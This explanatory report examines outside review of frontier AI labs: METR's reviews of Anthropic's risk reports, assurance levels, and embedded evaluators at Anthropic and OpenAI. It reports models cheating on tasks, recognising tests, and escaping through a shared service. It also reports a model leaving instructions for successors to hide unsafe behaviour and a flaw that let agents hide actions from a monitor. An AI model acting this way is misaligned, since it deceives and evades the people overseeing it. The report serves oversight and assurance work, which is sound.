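METR agreed with the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, and mostly agreed with the other two. It mainly objected that the model might pursue bad goals "instinctively", without writing anything down. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness had not distorted its tests. For some of the nine pathways, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotage, which might be easy if the company took no precautions.

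An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the earlier ones. METR recommended that Anthropic document incidents more thoroughly, test its monitoring systems on models with known faults and make more predictions about a model's performance.

In its summary, METR agreed that "catastrophic sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is low". Later in the review, it called the risk from internal use of Opus 4 "very low". The difference would matter for a formal opinion, because Anthropic has since used the two phrases as separate ratings. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment (AI acting against people's intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

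### Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6

METR raised more serious doubts about a later model, Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk from the model was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agree | The argument concentrated on one stage of training, but such goals could come from others |
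| Its tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree | Only minor objections |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Uncertain | The model may recognise that the scenarios are artificial |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree | Anthropic had too few direct measurements of those limits |

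An auditor could check the second claim against Anthropic's records, since it only describes what the tests found. But the third claim determines how much reassurance a clean result gives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience with earlier models suggests a 10% chance that a new model has dangerous goals. The tests would miss such goals 20% of the time, and they never raise false alarms. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has dangerous goals is:

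> (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02, or about 2%

If a model with dangerous goals recognises the tests often enough that they miss those goals 80% of the time, the same clean result leaves about an 8% chance that the model has such goals, which is barely different from the original estimate.

METR had some reason to think the tests missed problems. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though its methods for the two models were not identical. Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological flaws. The model had probably done worse in that experiment than reported, which was mildly reassuring, but the flaws made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

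METR recommended that Anthropic monitor closer to 100% of its staff's use of its coding tool, Claude Code, up from about 10% at the time. It also suggested using several different AI models for important reviews, so that one model's blind spot would not affect every review, and setting aside some tests that developers are not allowed to use to improve a model.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised version, dated 3 March, and omits two significant issues and six minor ones that were in the draft. METR published both the draft and the final review, so readers can see which problems it found before Anthropic fixed them. Financial auditors also ask clients to correct errors before signing off on the accounts, but the public normally sees only the corrected version.

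METR admitted that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. This resembles the reasoning that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. METR at least stated how much it relied on that record, and it still examined the argument. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has no such record.

The record can also be incomplete. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found the three breaches of outside organisations that it disclosed that month. While assembling material for METR in August, it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). These contained a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement in March was about public use, so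 the discovery doesn't contradict it. But the incident would have been relevant to the review, and nobody had noticed it.

### One argument as a tree

METR's next review, which it published in May, dealt with a simpler argument from Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). The worry is that a model able to do such work alone could rapidly produce more dangerous technology, including better AI. The argument in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) can be laid out like this:

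- Top claim: Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models pose a very low risk of catastrophe from automated R&D.
  - Claim 1: Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in important fields.
    - Claim 1a: AI research gives early warning of automation in the other fields. *(Judgement)*
    - Claim 1b: Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools. *(An evaluator must test this)*
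      - Evidence: in a survey of 16 staff, nobody believed that it could. *(An auditor could check this)*
  - Claim 2: If a model cannot fully automate R&D, the risk is low for now. *(Judgement)*

An auditor would start with the survey forms. Of the 16 people surveyed, three originally thought it likely that the model could soon replace a researcher, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. But one of them had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic was wrong to say that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR called this a significant issue in its original review, but removed it from the updated one because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

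A correct count would still have been weak evidence for Claim 1b. The most reassuring answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have answered "unlikely". METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

METR's experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work. An evaluator could instead give the model a sample of a junior researcher's tasks and compare its results with those of new staff. METR supplied part of the missing evidence from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field after months of public use.

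Neither auditors nor evaluators alone could settle the other two claims. METR thought Claim 1a was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. An expert might compare models' performance in AI research and in biology, but would still have to judge whether the pattern would hold for the next model.

METR was uncertain about Claim 2 because research might still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. A model could therefore be dangerous without fully automating research.

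METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of these gaps it thought the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish this". In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) added that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. A single "pass" or "fail" would have hidden this distinction. METR separately rates the information behind a claim, the quality of the reasoning and its own agreement with the claim, so readers can see when a developer has reached a plausible conclusion through a poor argument.

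### A combination of audit and evaluation

A safety case review resembles a compliance audit because the assessor judges a subject against criteria written beforehand. Here the criteria are mainly the developer's own claims and the standard of risk it says it has met. The evidence includes capability evaluations, so the assessor also needs to know how such tests go wrong.

The assessor can also question the criteria. METR could object that a staff survey did not support a developer's conclusion, whereas in the compliance audits that Illinois will require, a developer that promised only a staff survey would comply by carrying one out.

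It is less certain that another assessor would agree with METR. Two people could easily agree that one answer was missing from the survey but might disagree about whether AI research gives early warning about biology. Laying out the argument as a tree shows which disagreements could change the result, though assessors still need to use judgement.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

The argument had become much longer by August. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight main claims about misalignment alone, some with several supporting claims. Anthropic supports its claim that severe, hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" with four weaker claims that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, these can justify the stronger claim if they are independent, but not if a single mistake affects them all. The report also includes a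 review by Claude, which isn't independent because Claude is assessing its own risks.

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarizes their verdict as questioning Anthropic's methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

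METR had far more evidence for its next review, which returned to automated R&D. Over about 11 weeks, it studied internal data and interviewed employees. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

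METR also said that the public report "overall understates" how much AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself probably accounted for much of the increase. The estimate ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That article also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

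The findings support METR's May objection to Claim 2. AI seems to have sped up research considerably before it could do all of the work itself. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research by the August report.

### Weaknesses of the reviews

METR has no fixed pass mark. It calls an issue "critical" if the issue makes it significantly disagree with the main conclusion, but it doesn't define how much risk would count as "very low". British nuclear inspectors have numerical targets as a guide. For example, the highest acceptable risk that accidents at a site will kill any one person living nearby is normally one in 10,000 a year, and the long-term objective is one in a million. Nobody can yet calculate the risk from an AI model well enough to use such numbers, but a developer could state in advance which results would make it abandon its conclusion. In its first review,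 METR similarly asked Anthropic to identify the evidence its conclusion depended on.

People who write a safety case also tend to look for evidence that supports it. The Nimrod team did this, and Anthropic's staff survey may have had a milder form of the problem. Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a danger level. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with employees whose answers suggested higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on those employees, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

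An assessor can pick up the same bias by starting from the developer's argument. After its first review, METR explained that it had criticised Anthropic's case instead of building its own. One remedy would be for a second team to write the best argument that the model is dangerous, without first reading the developer's report. The assessor could then compare that argument with the developer's.

Redactions make it hard for anyone else to repeat the assessment. METR considered the 2025 redactions reasonable and said the only ones that mattered to its view concerned the computing power behind each model and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. But a year later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk,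 and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster, and so increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a serious reason, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers can't tell how much each reason influenced a particular redaction. A second assessor with the same access would help check METR's work without making anything public.

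Even an assessor who sees the unredacted report depends on the developer to disclose what is missing from it. In 2025, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. It was allowed to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, which is a good way to catch misleading statements, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand deliberate deception by a developer.

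Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's spring and October reviews. It did not use the veto, and the only redaction in the March review changed the wording of one minor issue. But readers would not see a review that a developer had blocked. Under terms announced on 15 October, six METR staff have employee-like access and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

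### How far companies must have their safety cases reviewed

Most of this work has been voluntary. Bowman and colleagues presented the first report as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, made regular risk reports mandatory, but it requires outside review only in certain circumstances, which depend partly on the models' capabilities. Anthropic said at the time that its models did not yet require such a review. METR still described the process as a pilot in March and May.

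Anthropic can also change the rules, because it writes the policy. The August report lists changes to governance, review and the scope of redactions since the previous report.

A bad review would not necessarily stop Anthropic either. According to thezvi, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises version 3 for abandoning Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Britain's nuclear regulator can refuse permission to an operator that fails to convince it, whatever the operator's competitors are doing.

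OpenAI's September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposes safety cases for training, when a model may already be dangerous but is not yet a product.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly counts training and fine-tuning as part of development, and says that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to deploy. A safety case written only for released models would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

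OpenAI's proposal is not a legal requirement. Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor the Illinois law requires an independent assessor to give an opinion on whether the developer's whole argument holds.

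## AI Assurance Levels and the first embedded evaluators

METR's early reviews of Anthropic's risk reports depended largely on what Anthropic chose to show it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. How far readers can trust them depends on how much evidence the evaluators can gather without going through the company. Brundage and colleagues published the best-known scale for this in January 2026, before either programme began, in their proposal for auditing frontier developers.

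### What a frontier AI audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues want an auditor to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against regulations, industry best practice and the company's own policies. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, claims that its monitoring software checks everything its internal AI agents do. The auditor could test the claim by comparing the monitor's logs with the agents' own records. Even if the claim were true, the auditor would still have to judge how well the monitor caught dangerous behaviour.

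This goes further than the audits Illinois will require, because a developer with a vague safety framework could still get a bad report. However, the criteria are less reliable, because few practices in the industry are old enough for auditors to agree on which is best.

The audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and governance. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", which means testing one component and drawing a conclusion about everything around it. For example, an evaluator who measured only the hacking skills of OpenAI's models would have learned nothing about the shared software service through which the models escaped in July.

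The paper's 48 contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which OpenAI later chose as assessors. They know the work well, but their organisations would benefit if companies adopted the proposal.

### The four levels

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw few conclusions beyond that system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.

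At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. An AAL-3 auditor relies even less on trust and covers more of the company's systems and processes. At AAL-4, verification is continuous, and the auditor can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion.

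Suppose Larkfield claims that it has no model more capable than the one it sells. At AAL-1, an auditor might test that model and take Larkfield's word that it has none more capable. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the training plans, ask how Larkfield divides its computing power between projects and interview the engineers. At AAL-3, the auditor might take usage records straight from the data centres. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to account for nearly all of Larkfield's computing power, including any it rented under another name, to show that nobody was training a hidden model.

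This example suggests why Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 and AAL-4 "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Auditors would need evidence the company could not have altered, and ways to examine its most valuable secrets without leaking them. An AI system could analyse the secret material and give the auditor only the results. But the auditor would have to trust that system, and the analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation made errors that their users missed for some time. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research on such methods, and the leading companies to try them.

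AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ from the limited and reasonable assurance that accountants give. An accountant can give either kind on the same question, with reasonable assurance requiring more work. A higher AAL also widens the question, from one system to the whole company. An evaluator may therefore have the access of a high level but the scope of a low one, and a single AAL would not show the difference.

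### Volkswagen's emissions tests

The Volkswagen scandal shows how a test can fail to resist deception. In the official US emissions test, a car runs through a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road.

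More laboratory tests would not have exposed the deception, because the cars would have passed all of them. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in several diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. For more than a year after the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

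In an AAL-1 evaluation, the company supplies the model and knows when the test will take place, so a dishonest developer could supply a safer version than the one it sells or uses internally. An embedded evaluator can look for such a difference by comparing the model's test results with records of its ordinary work. This check is weaker if the company selects the records, because it could leave out those that reveal the difference.

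Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. An evaluator therefore has to consider deception by the model as well as by the developer. AAL-4 is defined in terms of the developer's deception, so an evaluator could confirm that every record was genuine and complete and still misjudge a model that had hidden its intentions.

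### Anthropic's three tiers

Before the autumn programmes, outsiders had worked inside frontier developers only briefly. METR did the first embedded assessment in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

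The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October is much larger. Anthropic has given six METR employees computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

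Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. It has the right to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and it may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This is an improvement on METR's spring reviews, which Anthropic could have blocked.

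SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights. Anthropic's work with Faculty, which is part of its business partner Accenture, is also at an early stage.

CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Their concern is valid because the information needed to judge a risk can also help a rival. Details of a training method might show both how to build a better model and why that model has learned to deceive people. METR also works with several competing developers, which gives each of them a reason to be careful about what it shares.

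### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each agreement has its own terms. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

Apollo has the most detailed brief. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

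Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The fourth claim affects how credible the others are, because if a model can hide its reasoning, the absence of suspicious reasoning in OpenAI's records is poor evidence that nothing happened.

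OpenAI has restricted Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how the restrictions affected its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

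METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for problems that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. METR is also due to test OpenAI's monitoring systems, but the two organisations were still discussing the scope of those tests when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) appeared.

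Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, assessing the quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their unedited chains of thought. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

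Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it can't publish any results on internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, since a research model of that kind was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will get the complete findings, so it could act on a problem that the public never hears about.

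Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to understand its behaviour. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training and correct faults. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

### Formal attestation and management's representations

Under its agreement, Apollo can't include information from a conversation with an employee in a report unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently (Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

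Suppose Larkfield has a similar agreement, and an engineer tells an evaluator that staff ignored a monitoring alert in March. The evaluator can check the logs for the alert and publish the findings. If the logs no longer exist, the evaluator has to ask Larkfield to confirm the engineer's account. If Larkfield refuses, the evaluator can report the refusal but not what the engineer said.

Financial auditors also collect formal statements from companies. Near the end of an audit, senior managers sign a letter of written representations confirming, among other things, that they have given the auditor all the relevant records and disclosed any fraud they know of. Under auditing standards, these statements support other evidence but can't replace it. If managers refuse to sign, the auditor normally can't give a clean opinion and may have to withdraw.

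Both procedures put the company's statements in writing, but they have different effects. A financial auditor who hears from a clerk about an ignored warning can use that evidence in forming an opinion, whether or not the managers agree. Apollo can presumably let a conversation guide its investigation too, but OpenAI's refusal can keep what the employee said out of the report. A refusal also has less serious consequences for OpenAI, because Apollo has no standard clean opinion to withhold.

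Attestation does have advantages. Employees can be wrong or speak carelessly, and a formal statement makes the company responsible for the facts. EY might have been more careful with Wirecard if it had insisted on more than executives' spoken assurances. But a dishonest executive's signed assurance would have been no better evidence that the money existed than a spoken one.

The choice of interviewees matters as well. Suppose 200 people at Larkfield work on training and safety, and five of them know about the ignored alert. If the evaluator picks 20 people at random, the chance of meeting at least one of the five is:

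> 1 − (180 × 179 × 178 × 177 × 176) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.41

If Larkfield picks the 20, the chance could be zero. This could happen even if Larkfield is honest, because the managers who draw up the list may not know who saw the alert. The evaluator would then depend on one of the five coming forward. At OpenAI, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list. An employee who wanted to criticise a manager might well decide not to bother.

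### Placing the arrangements on the four levels

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues predates these arrangements, so it does not rate them. The levels in this table are an interpretation based on the published terms.

| Arrangement | Subject | Important limits | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; no access to model architecture | AAL-2 |
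| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication | AAL-1 at most |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Subversion by models | Agreed questions, models and interviewees | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in one training run | Narrower than METR proposed | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Alignment tests after training | Six weeks; selected models and tests | AAL-1 |
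| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers | None |

METR's position at Anthropic fits AAL-2 because its staff can look beyond individual models to the company's practices and can compare what managers tell them with internal records. It doesn't cover every risk that Brundage and colleagues list. It also falls short of AAL-3 because METR still relies on Anthropic's systems for most of its evidence and would struggle to prove that a record was missing.

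Apollo and METR will see material at OpenAI that outside testers rarely get, such as checkpoints and training records. That access is closer to AAL-2, but the narrow scope of their work is closer to AAL-1. Transluce will have less time and less material. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027, and Infobae reports that it intends to study how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. That would bring Transluce closer to AAL-2, because it would examine OpenAI's release decisions as well as the tests.

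Goodfire's work may do more for safety than any of the others, because it could help OpenAI correct a fault during training. But the work is hard to call assurance, because an assurance engagement must produce a conclusion for someone other than the company under examination. The public will get only whatever findings Goodfire publishes as it works.

### Complaints about access and staffing

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). She said conversations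 with staff help outsiders find their blind spots.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and has given each of them different terms. (Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.) In December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from reaching a definitive finding.

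OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards existed yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

The point about standards is only partly convincing. There was no agreed standard, but Anthropic had announced METR's terms a month earlier, and Charnock and colleagues had published detailed recommendations in September. They proposed that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a developer give its reasons whenever it refuses a request. OpenAI could have followed either example. Mowshowitz takes a reasonable middle position, welcoming the pilots because nobody forced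 OpenAI to run them, but saying they don't fulfil Altman's promise.

Anthropic's arrangement has drawn a different complaint from Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of inspectors with decades of experience, while METR's staff will struggle to keep up with the documents. But John Strand, who owns another security company, called the news the best he had seen all week.

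Krell is right if "audit" means a conclusion about the whole company, but six people can do a lot if they are free to choose what to examine. If they all work full time for 220 days a year, they have 1,320 working days between them. The three investigators at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach had 18 days on site. Even 1,320 days is too little time to read everything, so METR will have to decide which parts of Anthropic to leave unexamined. Its reports will be easier to interpret if it names those parts.

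### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is the public letter in which more than 100 researchers asked for evaluators without business ties to developers. The letter, published on 18 September, also contains four other conditions and provides a standard that neither company wrote. The judgements in the table are again an interpretation.

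| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with editorial control | Largely met | Largely met for Transluce, doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Partly met, since only METR has deep access | Met |
| Open methods, terms and findings | Largely met | Partly met |
| Protection from retaliation | Uncertain | Uncertain |
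| Access equal to that of senior risk staff | Mostly met | Not met |

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on the number of evaluators. Four organisations with different methods are less likely to all miss a problem than one working alone, provided they can compare findings. The letter also asks companies to let evaluators publish their disagreements with one another and with company staff.

Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

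The letter allows redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything of interest. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models goes beyond these exceptions too. But Transluce can take its concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which fits the letter's demand for access to the board.

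Anthropic falls slightly short on access. The letter makes exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other third parties, but these don't cover model architecture, which belongs to Anthropic. METR might need to know about the architecture to judge, for example, whether a new model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

Retaliation is the hardest condition to assess. A company that dislikes a report can retaliate without suing, by declining to renew a voluntary arrangement. Even an evaluator that takes no payment could lose its access this way.

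Several of the signatories lead organisations that might do the work, so they have an interest in generous terms. One is Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive. Two months after he signed a letter asking for the same access as a highly privileged employee, Transluce accepted much less from OpenAI. Transluce may have judged that limited access was better than none, but OpenAI also learned that a respected evaluator would accept those terms.

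### The White House Accord

OpenAI also says its pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

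OpenAI says it has agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The pilots partly fit that description. METR plans to test one control directly, the monitoring systems, and Apollo will examine whether safeguards would catch a subversive model. But most of the work concerns how models behave, and none of the four assessors has agreed to judge OpenAI's internal controls as a whole, as people would normally expect an external auditor to do.

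The accord would be a poor basis for an audit opinion unless someone wrote more detailed criteria. "Internal controls" could mean anything from a rule about who can approve a release to a system that stops agents from reaching the internet. A company could choose the narrowest meaning, hire a friendly firm to check it and claim to have kept its promise.

### Published results by early December

OpenAI's new pilots began too late to produce much by December. Transluce's was due to start only shortly before then, and Apollo's assessment will run for four months. However, METR and Redwood Research had already done a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. One researcher from each organisation studied the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They had access to code, documents and some technical staff.

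The external evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden many of an agent's actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

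The exercise was useful even though the public learned little from it. In three weeks, two people found flaws that OpenAI's staff had missed, as METR's researcher had done at Anthropic in March. The flaws were in the software around the model, so a tester outside the company with access only to the model could not have found them.

The most informative result for the public is METR's November review of automated research at Anthropic, which METR began before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR used internal data and interviews to show that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. Without that access, METR could only have suspected it.

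### What an embedded evaluator can conclude

An embedded evaluator could report on a developer's monitoring system in at least three ways:

An external reviewer can report a finding, such as "We found three ways for an agent to avoid the monitor." The reviewer can also give a risk judgement, such as "We think it unlikely that an agent could cause a catastrophe before the monitor caught it," or an opinion, such as "In our opinion, the company monitored its agents, in all material respects, as its policy requires."

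All the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can responsibly report findings, within the limits on what they may publish. A finding of a flaw is the easiest to defend, because it stays true even if the company chose which systems the evaluator could see. But the evaluator can't use it to estimate how many flaws remain elsewhere.

To judge the risk of a catastrophe, METR needs much broader knowledge, covering the model's abilities, its likely behaviour, the safeguards and how the company uses the model. At Anthropic, METR can investigate all of these to some extent, so it has some basis for calling a risk "low", as long as it explains its reasons and doubts. At OpenAI, METR might judge the risk from the training run it studied, but it would have little basis for a judgement about the company.

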